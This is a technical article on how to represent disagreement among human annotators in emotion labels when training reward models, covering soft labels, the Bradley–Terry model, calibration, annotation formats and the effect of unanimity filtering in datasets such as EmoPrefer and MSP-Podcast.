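# Representing ambiguous human emotion labels when training reward models

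## Background on emotion labels, reward models and calibration

Emotion recognition is the task of identifying the emotion a person expresses in their voice, face or writing. Systems that do this, and chatbots that try to comfort people, learn from human judgments. Raters, also called annotators, label a clip with an emotion or compare two outputs of a model and pick the better one. Raters often disagree, and most datasets handle this by keeping a single answer per item, usually the one most raters chose. This is called a hard label. A soft label instead records the share of raters who chose each answer.

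How developers handle disagreement among annotators matters when they turn emotion labels into a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored highly. If the reward reflects only the majority's choice, the model isn't rewarded for learning that some annotators chose differently.

Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues (2019) described this problem early in emotion research, in *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation*. They observed that emotion recognition lacks the unambiguous answers of speech and face recognition. Their framework, AMBER, gives every possible label a number that indicates how likely it is to represent the emotion at that moment. An ordinary single label is a special case in which one emotion gets a 1 and every other emotion gets a 0. This implies complete certainty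 about what the speaker expresses, which they regard as plainly false for much emotional speech. AMBER is a notation that covers named categories, numerical scales and rankings, and how to train a model on such labels is a separate problem.

### One clip and two replies

Ten raters listen to the same short clip of a person speaking. Five label it angry, three sad and two neutral. The hard label is "angry", although only half the raters chose it, and the soft label is 0.5 angry, 0.3 sad and 0.2 neutral. Ten raters then read two replies that a chatbot might give the speaker. Seven prefer reply A and three prefer reply B, so the hard label is "A" and the soft label is 0.7 for A.

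Attentive raters can easily produce splits like these. A speaker's tone may suggest anger while the words are neutral, and one rater may go by the tone and another by the words. *AmbER²* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this conflict between tone and words modality ambiguity. When judging the replies, some raters may want sympathy before advice, while others may want the advice straight away.

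The vote shares are estimates of the rater distribution, which is the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population would give each answer. Ten votes give only a rough estimate. If seven of the ten are for reply A, a standard 95% interval for its true share runs from about 40% to 89%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the true share is 70%.

### Two routes from judgments to a reward

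One way to train a reward model is to have raters compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train the reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, to give the preferred output the higher score. The trained reward model can score outputs that no rater has seen, and a second model learns to produce outputs that score highly.

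Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESCRAG-R1*, followed this route for emotional-support conversations. They collected 3,667 pairs of counsellor replies, trained a scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, and used the scores to train the model that writes the replies. The judgments came from GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, not from people. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred reply was at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least three. This filter removes close calls, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs has little chance to learn what a contested comparison looks like.

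Some datasets also contain comparisons made by people, though developers usually reduce them to hard labels. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three raters judged each pair of emotional-support replies and the majority decision became the label, so a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote look identical in the training data. *EmoPrefer* (2025) also took its final labels from a majority vote, with raters choosing which of two descriptions better captured the emotional state of a character in a video.

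The other approach replaces the reward model with a fixed formula that compares a model's emotion prediction with the stored labels. *R1-Omni* (Zhao, Wei and Bo, 2025) trained a model on video with sound this way, giving a reward of 1 if the predicted emotion matched the stored label and 0 otherwise, plus a further point for putting the answer in the required format. For the clip, the reward for matching the label would be 1 for "angry" and 0 for both "sad", which three raters heard, and "happy", which nobody heard. In *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes out a probability for every emotion, and the reward rises as those probabilities approach the raters' vote shares, so an output of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets the highest reward on the clip.

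Only the comparison route involves a reward model in the strict sense, a model that has learned from human judgments how to score outputs. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction when they say their formula removes the separate reward model that training from human feedback normally requires. A learned reward model can misjudge an output unlike anything in its training data, or exaggerate how strongly people prefer one reply over another. A fixed formula isn't learned, so its errors come from the stored labels or from how it compares them with the prediction.

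The format of the labels does not determine whether a system trains a reward model or computes the reward directly. *EmoGavel* (2026) uses emotion preferences, as a reward model would, but computes the reward directly, assigning 1 when the model's predicted preference matches the stored one and 0 otherwise.

Both routes often use the same training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples several outputs for each prompt, and each output receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

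### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that links its scores to the choices people make. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumptions about human choice behind the formula. Each reply has a utility equal to its score plus a random disturbance, and the rater picks whichever reply has the higher utility at that moment. The disturbance follows the same distribution for every reply, so the reward model cannot represent one reply as more divisive than another.

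Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and the developer minimises its average over the dataset. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by 2.94 points the loss falls to 0.05, and if it trails by 2.94 points the loss climbs to 3.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

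Both formulas depend only on the difference r_A − r_B, called the margin. Scores of 2.85 and 2 give the same probability and the same loss as scores of 102.85 and 102, so the data provide no reason to prefer either pair. Because raters compare replies to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the model's fit either. A reply to an angry speaker that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a reply to a sad speaker that scores 1.

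Some developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. Liu and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair's average towards zero and stops the scores from drifting during training. The penalty carries no information about which reply is better or by how much. GRPO subtracts the group average, so it would cancel a constant offset even without the penalty.

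A single score is therefore not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about reward models in general. The sigmoid does, however, convert the margin between two scores into a predicted share of raters who would choose A. A margin of 0 corresponds to 50%, a margin of 0.85 to 70%, as in the example, and a margin of 2.94 to 95%. The margin a model learns depends heavily on whether the developer trains it on hard or soft labels.

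Fang and colleagues point out that a reward model under Bradley–Terry can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two replies' scores, and that it would shrink the margin in the same way if raters found the replies equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process, in which labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the task, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. That view seems right. The formula is convenient and often accurate enough, but the 70% or 95% it yields may not be true of any actual group of people.

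### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version for classifiers, in which the model's top answer should be correct for 90% of the items where that answer has a probability of, say, 0.9.

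Nobody can look up the correct emotion of the clip, so researchers commonly count the majority label as correct. Baan and colleagues propose a definition of calibration that needs no correct answer. A model is calibrated on an item if the probability it gives to each answer equals the probability that a person would give that answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, measuring the error on an item as the gap between the model's probability for its top answer and the share of annotators who would choose that answer.

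In this sense, a model is overconfident when it gives an answer a higher probability than the share of people who would give that answer. For example, if a reward model's margin implies that 95% of raters prefer reply A, but only 70% do, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points, even though it correctly ranks A above B. Among twenty new raters, it would predict that one would choose B, when about six would.

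Scoring against the majority label can completely hide a model's overconfidence about how much people agree. Suppose a hundred comparisons each split 7 to 3, and a model always favors the majority's choice. Its accuracy is 100%, so it looks slightly too cautious if its probabilities are all 95%. It looks 30 points too cautious if they are all 70%, even though that matches the human split exactly. Baan and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier that reproduced the human distribution perfectly would still count as miscalibrated against majority labels wherever people disagree.

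The majority standard is fine for uses that need only the winner. But a reward also indicates how much better A is, and the person who reads reply A may be one of the three in ten who wanted B. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested standard reward models on general chatbot data and found that they favoured one response about as decisively when raters had split as when raters had agreed.

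### Disagreement, missing data and carelessness

A 70% probability for reply A can have several causes, and people tend to call all of them "uncertainty" or "noise". At least three need separate names, because the remedy for one doesn't fix the others.

The running example shows disagreement among people. Sethu and colleagues call this ambiguity and attribute it to subtle expression and differences in perception. Using a thousand raters instead of ten would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not remove it.

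Lack of data makes the model itself uncertain. Sethu and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for this, and the machine learning literature calls it epistemic uncertainty. A reward model trained on few comparisons about sad speakers may output a 70% or 95% preference for reply A with little evidence for either figure, and more training data does help here. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring how unsure a reward model is, explains how Bradley–Terry separates this uncertainty from rater disagreement in theory. The rater's vote is random, like the toss of a biased coin, while the underlying score is a fixed number. Disagreement therefore comes entirely from randomness in the vote, and any doubt about the score comes from lack of data. An ordinary reward model outputs the score without indicating how uncertain it is.

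Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity is harder in a working system. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two estimates on photographs of faces, one meant to capture ambiguity and the other meant to capture unfamiliar inputs. The ambiguity estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, but the unfamiliarity estimate also had a correlation of 0.59. For text, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared estimated ambiguity with rater disagreement across 23 emotion categories. With soft labels, the correlation was 0.49 on validation data, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78, and fell to 0.34 on test data. Both results concern emotion classifiers, so they are at best indirect evidence about reward models.

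Careless labelling is a measurement error. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) list sloppiness, misread instructions and technical problems with the interface, all of which better training, guidelines or software can reduce. They distinguish these errors from human label variation, their term for legitimate disagreement. The standard technical vocabulary makes this distinction less clear. "Aleatoric" uncertainty, usually contrasted with epistemic uncertainty, means randomness in the data, and *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) places both inter-rater disagreement and unreliable raters under that heading before separating them. A model that estimates aleatoric uncertainty well may therefore still be unable to distinguish legitimate disagreement from careless labelling.

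Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets in which over 30% of comparisons had diverging votes, and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to causes other than carelessness, such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified request. They developed their categories by reading 100 disputed examples from each dataset. When three of them labelled 50 more from each, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). The share could differ for emotional clips, since these datasets consist of general requests to chatbots.

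Vote counts alone cannot show whether disagreement about a particular item reflects different interpretations or mistakes. The two raters who called the clip neutral may have attended to the words, or they may have clicked through with the sound off. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which studies judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, helps separate these cases by collecting an explanation with each label and then having raters validate the explanations. A label counts as an error if the rater who gave it no longer stands by it.

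## Choosing what to ask raters about an emotion

Each of the ten raters who heard the clip could give only one answer, so a rater who heard both anger and sadness had to pick one, and one who heard nothing clear had to guess or settle for "neutral". Developers usually can't recover what the raters left out, so the wording of the question limits every training target they can build later.

### One category from a fixed list

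Under forced choice, each rater picks one emotion from a list. The vote shares add up to 1, so a model can learn them directly as a probability distribution. The format is quick, but it doesn't record any other emotions the rater noticed or how sure the rater was.

Raters often disagree when each must pick one emotion from a list. In *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, deflection and other indirect speech, three raters each chose one of eight emotions. They gave three different answers on 31.3% of the scenarios, which therefore have no majority label. Random choices would have produced three different answers about 66% of the time, so the raters weren't simply guessing.

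MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English podcast speech, uses forced choice for its main label. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes the final release, which has 267,905 speaking turns of roughly 3 to 11 seconds and at least five raters per turn. Each rater picks a primary emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, or selects "other" and types a word. The rater then ticks all the emotions they heard, using a longer list, and rates the turn on three numerical scales.

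The consensus label is the primary emotion with the most votes. On 48,180 turns (18%), the top emotions tied, and Busso and colleagues mark these "no agreement". A 2–2–1 vote among five raters counts as "no agreement", whereas a 2–1–1–1 vote gets a label that only two raters chose. A developer training a classifier on consensus emotions can't use the "no agreement" turns, although they are some of the best evidence of ambiguity in the corpus. The release includes every individual annotation, so a developer can still build soft labels for these turns.

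Busso and colleagues also discarded annotations they considered unreliable. Around September 2021 they noticed that some crowdsourcing workers, some of them probably bots, were labelling whole batches "happy". They removed 430 workers with 44,968 annotations and had university students redo the work. Students eventually supplied about two thirds of the 1.4 million annotations. Agreement on the primary emotion is now a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.23 in the earlier data that *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) examined. The share of clips without an agreed label fell only slightly, from 19.4% to 18%.

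Some of the higher agreement may come from teaching raters to agree. Students received weekly reports that ranked them by their agreement with their colleagues. Those below a threshold had to relabel clips on which they had disagreed with the others, and then saw the others' answers. This is a reasonable way to catch carelessness, but it could also train a rater with a legitimate minority view to answer like everyone else. The vote shares may therefore understate how much untrained listeners would disagree.

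### Why ten raters might split 5–3–2

Raters can produce the same soft label for different reasons. Suppose five of ten raters label a clip "angry", three "sad" and two "neutral". All ten may hear both anger and sadness, with eight choosing the emotion they would put first and two answering "neutral" because they can't decide. Or the speaker may be mumbling, and the raters are mostly guessing. Or the clip may seem clear to each rater, but some hear a raised voice as anger, some as distress and some as the speaker's ordinary way of talking.

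A chatbot should probably acknowledge both emotions if the speaker expresses both, and ask a question if it can't tell which one the speaker is expressing. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but asking raters an extra question might help. The table shows the expected answers, although real clips will often fall between the two cases.

| Extra question | The clip mixes emotions | The clip offers too little evidence | Raters perceive the clip differently |
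|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice | Raters who chose "angry" add "sad", and vice versa | Second choices scatter or stay blank | Few raters name the emotion that others chose |
| Intensity of each emotion | Most raters score both anger and sadness above zero | Most scores are near zero | Most raters score one emotion high and the other at zero |
| Stated confidence | High for both emotions | Low | High |
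| Repeat rating | The same rater may switch between anger and sadness | Answers change unpredictably | Each rater tends to repeat the earlier answer |

The confidence question should name a specific emotion, as in "How sure are you that you heard anger?" If raters are instead asked "How sure are you of your answer?", someone who is sure that the speaker sounds both angry and sad may report low confidence because they are unsure which to put first.

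*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested confidence ratings and second choices on tweets about vaccines, so it is at best indirect evidence about emotions. Raters assigned each tweet one of four stances and stated their confidence. Raters in a later round could add a second stance in uncertain cases. If a rater is 70% sure of one stance and names a second, the two get 0.7 and 0.3. If the rater doesn't name a second, the other three stances share the remaining 0.3 equally.

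Using the confidence ratings raised the classifier's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives each class equal weight, from 71.0 to 73.7 and reduced its calibration error from 0.171 to 0.107. Adding second choices raised macro-F1 to 74.5 and left calibration almost unchanged, so most of the improvement came from the confidence ratings. The test set contained only tweets on which confident raters agreed. The experiment therefore supports asking about confidence when one answer is right, but does not show whether the extra answers help a model match a split vote.

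Repeat ratings need a baseline, because people change their answers even when nothing important has changed. Öhman and Mohammad (2026) provide a rough one in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*. Students judged whether a word was positive, negative, both or neither, first on its own and later in a sentence. For four control words, the sentences were written to preserve the original reading, but the judgment still changed in 19.9% of cases. The order of the clips also matters, because raters compare each new clip with what they have just heard, as Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*. Shuffling the clips before repeating them would therefore be sensible.

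The experiment with words also shows that a lack of context can easily be mistaken for a mixture of emotions. Across all 50 words, judgments changed in 56.8% of cases once students saw a sentence, and the share of "both" answers fell from 23.2% to 8.9%. Single words are an extreme case, but a few seconds of a podcast also lack context. A model given a whole conversation may be trained on labels that reflect the uncertainty of raters who heard only one turn.

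### Several categories

If raters may choose several emotions, each emotion becomes a separate yes-or-no question. The training target is one probability per emotion, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. If eight of ten raters tick anger and seven tick sadness, the targets are 0.8 and 0.7. At least five raters must have heard both emotions, and this overlap could not be seen if each rater had to choose only one.

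*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) used this format for 58,009 Reddit comments. Its 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, could choose any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more were added if the first three had no label in common. With the extra raters included, at least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but three or more shared one on only 31%.

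The instructions blur one of the distinctions in the table, because a "neutral" label can mean either that the comment was calm or that the rater was unsure. Raters were to select an emotion only if they were reasonably confident of it, and to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain of any. A separate checkbox let raters flag especially difficult comments, but they used it for only 1.6% of the labelled data.

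Before training their classifier, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, and then every comment left without a label. This kept 93% of the comments. With three raters, the filter removes the minority view, so a comment that two raters labeled anger and one labeled sadness keeps only the anger label. However, they released all the raw ratings, and considered the roughly 4,000 comments without rater agreement particularly valuable.

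The filter also seems to remove mixed feelings. In the raw data, Öhman and Mohammad found a positive and a negative emotion together in 3.8% of individual emotional judgments, and in 16.3% of the judgments that contained several emotions. After filtering, 2.7% of comments with an emotion label had such a mix. The 3.8% is a share of judgments and the 2.7% is a share of comments, so they aren't strictly comparable, but pooling several people's labels should normally make mixtures more common.

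Even without a filter, vote shares don't show which labels a rater chose together. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) illustrate this with three raters in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*. Suppose one chooses fear and anticipation, another chooses only fear, and the third chooses "no emotion". The shares are 2/3 for fear and 1/3 for anticipation. They are the same if two raters choose only fear and the third chooses only anticipation, although no rater then chooses both. The shares also depend on how the developer treats blank forms. If the third rater in the first example leaves the form blank, the shares stay at 2/3 and 1/3 when the developer counts the blank as a "no", but become 1 and 1/2 when the developer leaves it out.

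Keeping each rater's full set of labels lets researchers separate some of these cases. Öhman and colleagues did this with two raters' labels for Ernest Hemingway's novella *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one rater chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Each also chose anger and disgust together more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the passages contain both. When the same rater chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each rater chose the two together less often than chance would predict. Fear and anticipation therefore look more like competing readings of one passage.

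Raters also have habits that carry over from item to item. In GoEmotions, Öhman and colleagues compared 76 raters with others who had read the same comments. Most gave close to the average number of labels, but one gave nearly two extra labels per comment. After allowing for how many labels each rater tended to give, raters still differed in how readily they merged neighbouring emotions such as anger and annoyance. With only three raters per comment, a soft label depends quite heavily on who read it.

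### Categories with intensity

Raters can also score how strong each emotion is. The training target can then be the average score or the full distribution of scores. BRIGHTER, a collection of texts in many languages, has English data in which 5 to 30 raters scored each of six emotions from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the emotion is absent, so researchers can separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is.

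Öhman and colleagues measured disagreement about both the presence and the strength of emotions in 5,655 English texts. Disagreement about presence varied considerably between emotions, with an average entropy (0 when everyone agrees) of 0.22 for anger and 0.46 for fear. Among raters who perceived the emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six emotions. An average score hides which kind of disagreement occurred, since a mean of 1.5 can come from raters who all chose 1 or 2, or from an even split between 0 and 3. Rating on a scale also takes longer, and people may use the scale differently.

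### The Hemingway case study

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) tested several training targets on the same sentences from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants read the whole book and then labeled 1,677 roughly sentence-length passages in order. They could choose up to three of eight emotions, select "no emotion", or type their own label. They also rated intensity from 0 to 10. All three were women in their mid-twenties and native English speakers from the same research group.

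Even this similar group disagreed a good deal. The two most active raters gave the same first emotion on 42% of the passages and shared at least one emotion on 62%. The third rater, rater 2, gave an emotion for only 184 passages. Raters could explicitly answer "no emotion", so her blanks probably mean that she didn't answer. Her agreement with rater 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 when blanks were counted as "no" and 0.39 on the 184 passages she labelled. The other two raters also agreed more on those passages than on the rest of the book, so the passages are easier than average and 0.39 can't be taken as her agreement with rater 1 across the whole book.

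Ohman and Koufakou trained the same small language model, BERT, on three kinds of target. The hard labels mark an emotion as present if any rater chose it, whereas the usual rule requires a majority. The plain soft labels are the share of the passage's raters who chose the emotion. The intensity-weighted labels scale each vote by the rater's intensity rating. For example, if two of three raters choose sadness, the plain soft label is 0.67. If those two rate its intensity 9 and 3, their votes become 0.9 and 0.3, and averaging these with 0 for the third rater gives a weighted label of 0.4.

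The table shows macro-F1, where higher is better, and the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the soft targets, where lower is better.

| Training target | Macro-F1, all raters | Macro-F1, without rater 2 | Cross-entropy, all raters | Cross-entropy, without rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.616 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 0.717 |
| Vote share | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.564 |
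| Intensity-weighted | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.548 | 0.578 |

Hard labels gave the best F1, and both kinds of soft label gave probabilities closer to the raters' votes. This is the most convincing result, and it holds with and without rater 2. The effect of removing her is less clear. F1 fell slightly for every target, while cross-entropy got worse for two targets and better for plain vote shares. Ohman and Koufakou conclude that her few labels carried useful information. But they ran each configuration once, with one random seed and no separate test set, and the differences in F1 are 0.016 or less. The case for recording blanks separately from "no emotion" is much stronger than the case for keeping or dropping this rater.

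The result for intensity needs even more caution. A weighted target of 0.4 might mean that a few raters heard a strong emotion or that everyone heard a faint one. It no longer estimates the share of people who would choose the emotion, so a model that learned it perfectly could still be miscalibrated in the sense used here. The original paper also describes an intensity rating for each emotion, but the later paper by Öhman and colleagues describes an overall rating for the passage and does not use it for individual emotions. If the later description is right, the weights could not separate a strong emotion from a weak one in the same passage.

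The vote shares are also coarse. Each passage had just under two raters on average, so a typical share is 0, 1/2 or 1. A study with three similar raters and one book can show that these choices affect a model, but not how large the effects would be elsewhere.

### Scales such as valence and arousal

Raters can also score an emotion on scales instead of naming it. Busso and colleagues asked for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong), each from 1 to 7. These ratings can separate cold anger from hot anger, which the category "anger" lumps together, but they can't always separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and agitated. Developers usually train on the average rating, although they can also train on the spread.

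Averages are particularly poor at recording mixed feelings. If five raters give a clip a valence of 2 and five give it 6, the average is 4, the same as if all ten had found it neutral. Keeping the individual ratings reveals that split, but it doesn't help when a single rater hears both relief and grief and settles on 4. Separate scales for positive and negative feeling would record both, and Öhman and Mohammad point out that psychologists already use them.

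Some developers skip the valence question and infer valence from emotion categories, treating joy as positive and anger as negative. Öhman and Mohammad tested this on English, Arabic and Spanish tweets with independent valence ratings. Among tweets rated clearly positive or negative, their simple model got the direction wrong on 33.6% of those labelled with both positive and negative emotions, and on 2.7% of the rest. Surprise and anticipation labels were almost no help in predicting valence. Inferring valence from categories therefore works for plainly happy or angry texts but not for ambiguous ones.

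### Free description

A rater who finds no suitable option can type one, if the form allows it. In MSP-Podcast, the most common words typed for the primary emotion were "confused", "excited" and "concerned". All three emotions were already on the longer list of secondary emotions, so a longer primary list would have covered many of these answers. Even the longer list didn't cover every answer. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark for speech emotion recognition, counts 17 options in the secondary question, including "other", and raters still typed words such as "curious" and "hopeful".

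Typed answers can also show that two raters agree more than their labels suggest. For one Hemingway passage, rater 1 chose anticipation and fear, while rater 3 left the first emotion blank and typed "pessimism". Ohman and Koufakou suggest that pessimism may be a blend of anticipation and fear. For another passage, about chewing raw fish to stay alive, both raters chose anger and anticipation, and rater 3 added "determination". Several other typed words, including "contempt", "hope" and "remorse", are names for blends in the theory the eight categories come from. The raters seem to have been describing blends that the form couldn't record as blends.

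Words that raters type themselves are hard to use as training targets because few raters choose the same one. Busso and colleagues mention an earlier project that used a word dictionary to sort typed words into positive, negative and ambiguous. This captures the emotion broadly but loses the detail that led the rater to type a word. Ohman and Koufakou left typed labels out of their models, and warn that doing so can make raters appear to disagree less than they did. Whole sentences carry even more detail, but developers can't count votes on them, so they usually ask people to compare descriptions instead.

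### When words and voice point to different emotions

None of these formats asks which cue a rater relied on. In *AmbER²*, Wu and colleagues tried to model conflicts between voice and words without asking raters anything more. Their system makes three predictions for each clip, one from the audio, one from the transcript and one from both together. The combined prediction s learns from the raters' vote shares y and from the two separate predictions p_m, using the loss

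λ₁ JS(y, s) + λ₂ Σ u_m JS(s, p_m).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. The weight u_m is larger for the separate prediction that is closer to the raters' votes on that clip. If the audio suggests anger, the transcript suggests neutrality and most raters said "angry", the combined prediction learns mainly from the audio.

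Wu and colleagues compared this with the same architecture trained on a standard cross-entropy loss. On IEMOCAP, about 12 hours of conversations between actors, divergence from the raters' votes fell from 0.216 to 0.193 and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.3%. On MSP-Podcast, divergence fell from 0.368 to 0.328 and accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.0%, but weighted F1, which gives common emotions more influence, dropped from 0.552 to 0.445. The paper's headline improvement of 20.3% in one measure of overlap with the votes is relative to a prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash; the improvement over its own baseline was 2.7%.

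These results are decent evidence that the full method matches vote shares better than the baseline, but weak evidence about conflict between voice and words, because the baseline lacks both parts of the new loss and either could have produced the gain. On MSP-Podcast, the improvement was largest where disagreement was low to moderate, although Wu and colleagues say the method is especially useful for highly ambiguous clips.

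A more basic problem with treating the gap between the audio and text predictions as ambiguity is that the gap can come either from a contradictory clip or from one model being worse at recognising emotion, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Human ratings would be a better test. One group could listen to the voice with the words made unintelligible, another could read the transcript, and a third could hear the original clip.

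## Collecting preferences between emotional descriptions or replies

Asking raters to compare two outputs avoids some of the problems with emotion lists. A rater who hears both anger and sadness in a clip can pick the description that better captures the mixture, instead of having to choose one emotion. But raters may also prefer a description because it is longer or better written, and developers often discard comparisons before training if raters disagree on them.

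### What raters compare

Raters compare either two descriptions of a speaker's emotional state or two replies to a conversation, and many rating forms also allow ties. Comparing replies adds another source of disagreement, because raters who agree on the emotion may still prefer different kinds of support.

The question raters are asked determines what counts as a better reply. In *ER-EDF* (2026), raters heard a spoken conversation and chose the more empathetic reply, considering whether it suited the context and the emotion. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) favours replies that encourage people to express their feelings freely, and ranks them with a tree search over ways the conversation might continue. Two raters checked 160 of its emotional-support pairs. When their answers differed from the ranking, they had often chosen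 a tie, perhaps because they couldn't foresee how the conversation would develop. Asking about a reply's later effect may therefore produce more ties than asking which reply sounds kinder.

### EmoPrefer and the unanimity filter

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) present comparisons between video descriptions as a way to evaluate them without a reference description, which is expensive to write and often incomplete. Their paper, *EMER-Ranker*, is an earlier version of *EmoPrefer*. They started with 1,368 videos that appear in both MERR-Fine and MER-Caption+, which are existing collections, and took one description of each video from each collection. Both collections describe faces, voices and context in detail, which was meant to keep the comparisons from being trivial.

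The candidate raters were master's students in the researchers' lab who already studied emotion. Each labelled 12 clips on which eight outside raters had all chosen the same emotion, and three students qualified by matching at least 75% of those labels. This test screens out people who misread clear emotions, but it doesn't show how the students who qualified handle ambiguous ones. Three people from one lab may also agree with each other more often than ordinary listeners would.

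The three raters then judged every pair, choosing the first description, the second or a tie. Two raters agreed on average 69.31% of the time without ties and 59.23% with them. Chance agreement would be 50% for two equally common answers, so raters still disagreed considerably even without ties. The researchers kept only the 574 of 1,368 pairs (42%) on which all three raters agreed.

If 59.23% is the raw share of pairs on which two raters agreed, about 52% of all pairs had a two-to-one vote and about 6% received three different answers. Most of the 794 discarded pairs would then have had a majority, although some of the two-to-one votes will have been two for a description and one for a tie.

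Requiring unanimity removes most labelling mistakes when one description is clearly better. Suppose each of three raters independently picks the wrong description 10% of the time. The majority label is then wrong 2.8% of the time, but only 0.14% of unanimous labels are wrong. Unanimity is therefore a sensible filter for testing whether a model can recognise a clear winner.

A reward model, however, also needs to learn how strongly people favour the winner, and unanimous votes exaggerate that strength. The table shows this effect for a large set of comparisons with the same true split, assuming three raters vote independently and never declare a tie.

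| True share preferring A | Labels for A, one rater | Labels for A, majority of three | Labels for A, unanimous pairs only | Pairs kept by the unanimity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 77% | 28% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 93% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% | 73% |

If 70% of people prefer A and the filter keeps only pairs on which all three raters agree, 93% of the remaining labels favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin that fits the labels triples from 0.85 to 2.54. With n raters, the filter multiplies the margin by n, so adding raters while still requiring unanimity exaggerates the preference more. The filter also removes closely contested pairs more often than clear ones, leaving the reward model fewer examples of them.

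Single votes don't have this bias. Each vote gives little information about its own pair, but across many similar pairs, the share of votes for A is close to the share of people who prefer A.

Requiring unanimity also removes nearly all the ties. *Style over Substance* (2026), a later audit of the data, found a preferred description in 563 of the 574 pairs, leaving only 11 ties. A reward model trained on this set would learn almost nothing about descriptions that people find equally good.

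*EmoPrefer* also tested whether existing multimodal models could replace the raters. The best one, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 67.21 in weighted F1, where random guessing gives about 50. Its answer stayed the same on only 79% of pairs when the two descriptions were swapped. The paper treats the human agreement of 69.31% as an upper bound, but the model is probably much further below human performance than these figures suggest. The human figure includes pairs that the filter later removed, while the model's score covers only unanimous pairs, on which the three raters agree by definition.

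### The MER 2026 preference track

*MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for emotion recognition systems. In one track, the systems predict which of two descriptions people prefer. The training data consist of the 574 unanimous pairs and a second set, EmoPrefer-Data-V2, with 2,096 pairs, each judged by a single rater, so almost four fifths of the training labels come from one person's vote.

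A single vote can't show whether raters would disagree about a pair. If the rater preferred the first description, nine others might all have agreed, or five of them might have chosen the other one. The second set does keep ties, which make up 471 of its 2,096 labels (22%), compared with 2% of the unanimous set. The difference gives some idea of how often people see no clear winner, although the two sets contain different descriptions.

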